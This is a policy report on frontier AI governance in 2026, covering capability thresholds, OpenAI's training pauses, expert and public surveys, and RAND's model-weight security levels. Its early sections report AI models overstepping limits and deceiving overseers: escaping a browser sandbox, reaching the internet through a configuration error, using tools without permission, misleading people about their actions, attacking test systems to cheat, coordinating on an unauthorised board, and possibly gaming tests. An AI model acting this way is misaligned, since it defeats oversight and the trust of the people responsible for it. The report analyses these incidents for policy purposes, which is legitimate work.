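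OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that material from the benchmark had influenced the result, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

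OpenAI therefore planned to give only a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, with a programme for defenders to follow. The ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is the strongest case so far for conditional rules. OpenAI had written down what to look for, and in August it acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, as Karnofsky's buffer would require. The company had to use judgement later, when deciding whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

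### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

The written thresholds had less to do with the pauses in training. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. The company cited the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

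Another pause followed on September 20, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Again, the company was responding to something a model had done, and no test had shown a new capability.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its developers had wanted a model that would work more independently and not give up easily at obstacles. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes tried to use tools without permission and was more likely to mislead people about what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes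 failures on safety and alignment, including honesty.

These were failures of conduct. GPT-6.1 could have failed this way without being more capable than its predecessor, so a rule based only on capability could have let it through. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model fell short of the level the company required, which suggests that OpenAI had a standard in mind before it decided. But its public explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", which sounds more like judgement than a fixed trigger. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

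Some of these judgements have since become rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before internal use and another before public release. OpenAI wrote these rules after the July incident, which a written rule might have prevented.

### Thresholds set by the companies they bind

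Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards, which it first applied that month, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. OpenAI has also changed its rules. Under the 2023 version that Karnofsky quotes, it could deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In 2026, it released Astra after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

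Some of these changes may be sensible. Anthropic, for instance, turned its early threshold for autonomous replication into a prompt for more tests after deciding that the capability didn't justify the third level of safeguards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, by contrast, argues that someone writing a trigger in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, and that models have since done that or come close. Either such a trigger would have been too sensitive, or people have got used to things that once alarmed them. An outsider can't easily tell which, and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

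Independent checks are the obvious remedy. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to a committee of its foundation's board. Both arrangements leave the final decision inside the organisation. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that companies file their if-then plans with a public authority and post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. He expects resistance because fixed triggers take discretion away from managers. Publishing the plans has some value even without outside enforcement, because it lets outsiders challenge a company's conduct, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

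### Competitors who carry on

Anthropic mainly defends its rewrite by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace of development. Karnofsky anticipated this and allowed for escape clauses that release a company from its commitment if a rival that hasn't made the commitment is close to building a more capable model. Companies can sign a commitment with such a clause more easily, but it stops binding them when competition is close.

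Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. The ambiguity that Anthropic found in its thresholds could have the same effect on companies.

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the objection, because OpenAI stopped training more than once during intense competition. But they lasted days or weeks, and a pessimist may want a company to give up its lead for a year. OpenAI doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. The proposed federal emergency order is another attempt to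 move the decision outside the companies. National law would apply equally to American companies, but security hawks would point out that it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might hide an ability or behave better than usual. Anthropic says it can't guarantee continued protection against sabotage by its models, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In the invented example, the miss rate would then be highest for the most capable models, where a miss matters most.

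After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognised that it was being tested would get the same score.

One answer is to depend less on any single test. OpenAI monitors models' reasoning and actions during use, and measures how reliably its monitors can detect misconduct. Monitoring could catch a model that behaves well in an evaluation and badly at work, though perhaps only after it has started to do damage. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the systems that contain them. Hiding an ability is also harder when testers try hard to draw it out, by retraining the model or giving it better tools. Karnofsky considers this effort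 necessary even for models that hide nothing.

### Evidence that arrives too late

A critic in the discussion of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* describes conditional rules as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. Anthropic's slow biology studies support that worry. The Hugging Face incident does too, because a rule that applies only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent it.

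Late results and test errors make each other worse. If the test in the invented example misses 30% of severe cases, and half of the preventable damage happens before the result arrives, the loss in the severe world rises from 45 to 73. Disclosure is then better in both worlds, with a loss of 70 in the severe world and 1 in the other.

Companies can reduce the delay by testing during training and acting before they are certain, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This works best where tests are quick, as they are in cybersecurity, and where developers have already worked out the safeguards. Karnofsky himself warned against assuming that conditional rules would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if they arrived within a few years. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's view that there will be no second chance would want strong safeguards in place before the test.

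## What people on opposite sides agreed to when they met

The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor spent much of 2025 criticising each other's forecasts. In November they published a list of eleven things they agree on. Several other projects have also brought pessimists and optimists together. Those that looked for policies both sides could support had far more success than those that tried to narrow their differences about the risk.

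### The joint essay

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft from these and other conversations. Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then joined them in revising it until all six were satisfied.

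Six of the eleven points concern policy.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it. Fund research, treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and build controls that work anyway. | The AI Futures group expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them. |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. | The AI Futures group might hand over important decisions once somebody has rigorously shown a system to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the job of controlling AI. |
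| Transparency | Require developers to disclose safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. | No stated difference. |
| Government expertise | Governments should be able to track AI, evaluate models and coordinate defences that AI companies can't build alone. | No stated difference. |
| Adoption | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good and can help defenders. | How long adoption will stay gradual. |
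| Secret intelligence explosion | Very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it. | The AI Futures group expects automated AI research to cause such an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to prevent it. |

The two sides agree most on measures that give outsiders more information. Their disagreement over alignment could matter a lot, because a government with a fixed research budget would spend more on alignment if it believed Kokotajlo's group, and more on monitoring and other controls if it believed Narayanan and Kapoor.

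The list omits licences, chip export controls and open models, although the two sides' earlier writings conflict on how widely powerful AI should spread. Both sides had supported transparency and whistleblower protection before they met, so the essay mostly confirmed an existing agreement.

### How the shared forecasts have held up

The other five points are mainly forecasts. All six writers thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. That forecast looks right so far. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on the standard set-up, and 99.9% with context-management features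 designed by OpenAI.

The two sides had already disagreed about what benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of how well AI does real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI Futures group thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

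The six also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress only moderately, because other parts would become the bottleneck. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, found in September that the frontier score on its index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Astra's score is close to that trend. But research done in August mostly affects models that come out later, so this has been a weak test of what the six expected.

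Two forecasts look weaker. The writers expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to act autonomously for long, until it could do virtually everything people can. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and that agents had been coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The writers also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. More than two years before that date, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many with proofs that a computer can check. Some of the other results may contain errors, and proving theorems is different from running a biology laboratory.

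If both sides expect much the same events until 2029, a government can't use those events to tell which side is right. The writers say they are working on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones.

### Eight weeks of argument about the risk

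The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tried to find out why people's risk estimates differ so much, in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. Some critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or hadn't heard the case for AI risk from people who could make it well.

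The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, presented the results in 2024. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and the other two were subject experts. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

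Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays by Karnofsky, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts in three further sessions.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Although the sceptics' median rose, their mean estimate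 fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Testing can supply such evidence, but no single result is likely to end the dispute.

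In a later check of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. This weakens an argument made by one reader in a comment on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, that a case for high risk must be weak if it can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting records.

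The two groups in the 2023 project agreed on some points despite their different headline estimates. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. If many sceptics think that way, the two camps could support similar policies without agreeing on the probability. However, this is the expected-value reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and we can't infer from one participant's remark what the other sceptics would accept.

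### Ball and Kokotajlo's transparency proposals

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found agreement soon after a fight over legislation. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and they went on disagreeing about it. But in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they jointly proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

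1. When a developer first sees a major new capability in a model, it tells the public, without revealing how it got there. A government institute could publish the news and keep the company's name secret.
2. Developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
3. Developers publish their *safety cases*, which explain why they believe a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They can remove trade secrets first.
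4. Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, with SB 1047's final text as a starting point.

Ball and Kokotajlo favoured transparency because they thought it had less downside than other rules and a better chance of wide support. Their proposal would not require a regulator to approve safety cases, which makes it easier for opponents of licensing to accept. A pessimist would object that a company could publish an unconvincing safety case and carry on. The first measure also uses each company's own safety plan to define a major capability, so a company could change what it had to disclose by changing its thresholds.

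Ball continued to look for acceptable forms of regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large AI developers instead of rules for particular models or uses. Ball then joined the White House science office, and California later enacted some of the ideas he had shared with Kokotajlo.

### RAND's two conditions

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for more general agreement in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and if rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough for anyone to build the institutions this requires.

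A security hawk and a pessimist could both accept these conditions but might disagree about how to meet them. The hawk may think an American lead would provide stability, while the pessimist may think the race itself destroys it. Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, are more specific and want a more resilient AI ecosystem and better ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their approach would suit a hawk who worries about surprise attacks, but it offers little to someone who thinks the main danger is a company training a model it can't control.

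### Who took part and who would pay

People who join projects with their opponents are probably more willing to compromise than people who refuse. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) faced this problem in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which studied joint research by scientific opponents. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Only 29 replied, none of whom had dropped out of a collaboration. These 29 reported few serious conflicts and good research, but even they rarely abandoned their original theories.

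The joint essay also represents only some kinds of optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor favour public oversight, but an industry accelerationist might have rejected mandatory audits during training, and a security hawk might have asked what Chinese intelligence would learn from public reports about the latest capabilities.

None of the six writers had to pay for an audit or delay a product, and no company or government signed the essay. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* does support mandatory disclosure of safety frameworks and test results, partly because people disagree about catastrophic risk and policymakers need evidence. But Anthropic already published such documents, so this rule would cost it little. Its support is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a more expensive rule.

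Funding may also influence which conversations take place. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 forecasting project and also helps fund RAND's centre on AGI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

These projects show that some well-informed people who reject high estimates of catastrophic risk still want audits and whistleblower protection. Surveys are better evidence of how common that combination of views is.

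### Whether scientific bodies could broker wider agreement

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls for a much larger and more representative process, led by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani argues that existing efforts, such as an international report by 96 experts, mainly summarise evidence, and that no organisation had an established way to turn evidence into agreement among scientists.

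His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel selects authors for their knowledge and for balance between regions and disciplines. The authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

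Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials, including a standing working group and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. He would first take up technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which capability evaluations can be trusted and whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Better answers would help with conditional rules whichever side is right about catastrophe.

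Bommasani expects some researchers to say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others to say that the field is too divided. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy work, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of effort brought them together. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on how to measure it. The conference's dependence on industry money is another problem. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review, but that would be harder when a finding could cost its sponsors billions.

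He raises the most serious objection himself. IPCC reports tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, where agreement is easier, so they may play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A consensus report might therefore contain little about catastrophe, and readers could wrongly conclude that the risk is low.

Speed is another difficulty, since the IPCC produces its main assessment about every five years and Anthropic's biology studies were already too slow to keep up with new models. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI inspired by the IPCC, though Bommasani thought its function was still unclear. Smaller groups can move faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) presents advice from a state working group that informed California's transparency law, SB 53, but a governor's working group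 has a weaker claim to represent the whole field.

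## What surveys of experts and the public show

In spring 2023, a few months before Anthropic published its first safety framework, researchers at GovAI asked specialists which safety practices AI companies should follow, and the specialists endorsed almost all of them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied (55.4%). Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

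Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of seven practices for companies: assessing risks before deploying a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, letting third parties audit it, having people attack it to find weaknesses, restricting unsafe uses, monitoring how people use it, and reviewing research for possible harm before publishing it. On average across all the practices surveyed, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed.

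Some of the most popular practices would have required little extra effort from the companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, already had people attack their models to find weaknesses. Support was weaker for steps that involved a government or a competitor. Third-party audits had an average rating of 1.8, compared with 1.1 for registering large training runs with a government, 0.9 for telling a government before deploying a powerful model, and 0.4 for telling other AI companies. The most disputed statement, with 16.2% against it, was that companies shouldn't deploy a model much more capable than any existing one.

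Company employees gave higher ratings overall than academics or people from civil society. But they gave a lower rating than academics to telling a government before deployment (0.5 on average, against 1.5). They also seemed less supportive of pausing development after finding a dangerous capability (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). Neither difference was statistically significant in a sample with 25 company employees and 13 academics.

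Schuett and colleagues admit that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They recruited people who specialise in AGI safety and governance, who are likely to be more worried than most AI researchers. They asked respondents for their gender and sector but not for their risk estimates, so the survey can't show whether optimists agreed. Some experts in Field's later survey thought catastrophic risks were overstated but still worth researchers' concern, which doesn't mean they would accept an audit.

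Schuett and colleagues also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Two people can both support a "third-party audit" but imagine very different things. A company might picture an auditor it chose, who spends a week on a finished model and reports privately. A pessimist might want an auditor who sees the model during training and can stop its release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, concluded that outside testing "appears optional" at one developer, which promises outside stress tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and good testing is available.

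### Public support for testing and other rules

Americans also support a wide range of rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a national Gallup survey, which Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates to September 2025. In the survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted the company to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester.

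In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, asked 1,007 likely voters about more specific measures. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which are less reliable than random samples. The table gives some of the results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
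| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 68% | 70% |
| Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Standards led by government instead of companies | 67% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Controls on AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

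Only about 340 respondents were Republicans, so gaps of a few points mean little. The largest gap was on export controls, as one would expect if security hawks are more common among Republicans. Voters of both parties rejected full preemption, a federal ban on state AI laws. Only 16% of all voters wanted it, while 50% would let states regulate until Congress acts and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

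This doesn't mean that people trust the government to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate it effectively, reversing the earlier pattern.

A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems had the broadest support, with 86% of voters wanting one. The question included no details of how the switch would work. The institute lists several possibilities, including licences for the chips that run AI, cutting off customers' access to a model, and turning off a data centre's power. An accelerationist might accept a power shut-off but oppose chip licences.

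The polls are also more useful for comparing Democrats with Republicans than for comparing optimists with pessimists. Nor is it clear which age group is more optimistic. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 or older. Younger voters were also less likely to prefer required government review to a voluntary process (50%, compared with 65% of all voters). But Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a different poll that September, which found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. That poll used a random sample of adults and a different question, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

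### Slower development and its price

The AP-NORC Center conducted that second poll, interviewing 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, 65% of whom said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

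These questions leave out the downsides of slower development or more regulation, but one Gallup question included a tradeoff. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

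The tradeoff may not explain the whole 17-point gap between the 80% and the 97% who wanted rules in general. The 80% also had to reject a competing option, and they were asked about maintaining rules, which might sound safer than adding new ones. A cleaner test would ask all respondents the same question but mention the tradeoff to a randomly chosen half.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20, 2026, shows how misleading it can be to compare answers to different questions. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the same poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than the United States staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite. Support for caution looks higher when people have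 to weigh it against American leadership, probably because nearly a third of respondents had no opinion on a slowdown, while almost everyone answered the other question. It is also easier to endorse "safely and responsibly" than a specific action.

Democrats and Republicans differ more clearly on questions that mention China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to accept that risk, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

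Many people want AI developed cautiously but also want the United States to stay ahead of China. In March 2025, most voters told Change Research that they wanted to keep America ahead and slow China's progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. An agreement that slowed both countries might satisfy them, but a purely American slowdown would force them to choose between caution and the lead, and security hawks and pessimists disagree about which to choose.

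Jobs are an unusual thing to ask people to give up for AI regulation, because many people expect AI itself to take them. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Someone who fears losing work to AI may see slower development as a benefit and would lose out only if regulation delayed other things they wanted, such as better medical treatments.

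### A randomised comparison in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide better evidence on trade-offs. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries using a *conjoint experiment*, which asks people to choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had a goal (safety or innovation), an authority (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international). No proposal could have both goals, so people couldn't choose one that promised both safety and innovation.

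Safety beat innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The margin was much narrower than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, partly because people were also weighing the other two features. Pairs in which both proposals had the same goal would also pull the figures toward 50%.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The 2,029 British respondents also preferred government authority and international rules. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, which makes it harder to tell how popular a joint slowdown would be.

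Lundgren and Tallberg come closest to asking whether people who disagree about AI's risks agree on policy. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support regulation and put more weight on safety. Left-right ideology made no difference to either. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, so surveys of the public may overstate how willing officials and executives are to slow innovation.

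The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. In a workplace, "safety" could mean keeping one's job or avoiding constant surveillance, so people who prefer it don't necessarily have preventing catastrophes in mind.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about three approaches to advanced AI, two at a time. When they chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When mandatory safety standards were the alternative, support for the ban fell to 21%, and 66% chose the standards.

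The same thing happened with local data centres. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Those guardrails combined transparency rules with security standards and retraining for workers, so the result doesn't show how popular transparency rules are on their own.

Someone who wanted to stop AI development could therefore quote the 63% from this poll, and an opponent could quote the 21%. Support depends on the available alternatives, as regret does in decision theory. The result favours moderate measures, since most voters who chose a ban over no rules seem to want rules more than the ban.

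The wording of the options could also have influenced the answers. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option without regulation left users responsible for illegal activity. The majority might have been smaller if the wording had mentioned the medical advances that accelerationists fear losing.

### The November 2026 exit poll

Opinions about AI matter more to politicians if people vote on them. In an NBC exit poll for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23% who said crucial and 33% who said major, but describes the question as being about data centres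 alone. The difference matters because someone can oppose a data centre over its noise without worrying about what AI might do.

Most opponents of data centres seem to have local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building one in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents' written explanations mentioned environmental harm, 15% quality of life, and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre.

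The 56% also looks less impressive beside other issues, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) found in its own exit poll that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

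Voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures restricting data centres, even though CBS polling earlier in the year had found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. These votes are stronger evidence than survey answers of what people will give up, but the benefits they voted for were, like the tax revenue, mostly local. Someone who votes to protect the town's water supply might not accept slower medical research to prevent a disaster they think unlikely.

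## Security assessments of AI companies and their model weights

Most Democrats and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted cybersecurity requirements for AI developers. A model's weights are the most valuable thing such requirements would protect, because a thief who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words.

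Security hawks worry mainly about who gets stolen model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival country could erase potentially years of technological advantage by stealing them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rival could use the model at once, with no research of its own. It would still need chips to run the model, which is one reason hawks also want export controls.

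Pessimists worry more about the loss of safeguards. A thief can train out those that are part of the weights and doesn't have to run separate programs such as Anthropic's classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons for care. Theft also makes it harder for a leading company to be cautious. A company that is six months ahead can use two of those months for extra tests and still be ahead, but it loses that lead if a rival has the same weights.

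### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 kinds of attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels to match five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation, at most | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary access controls and a reputable cloud provider |
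| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Industry best practice everywhere, with weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few copies, staff access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
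| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Storage cut off from every outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The budgets are what the attacker spends, so they don't indicate what the defence costs. Insiders are in the third class despite having far less money, because they already have access. The most capable countries can run more than 100 operations in the fourth class each year, but only a handful in the fifth.

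Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another, since excellent software security won't stop someone who bribes an employee or finds a forgotten copy of the weights.

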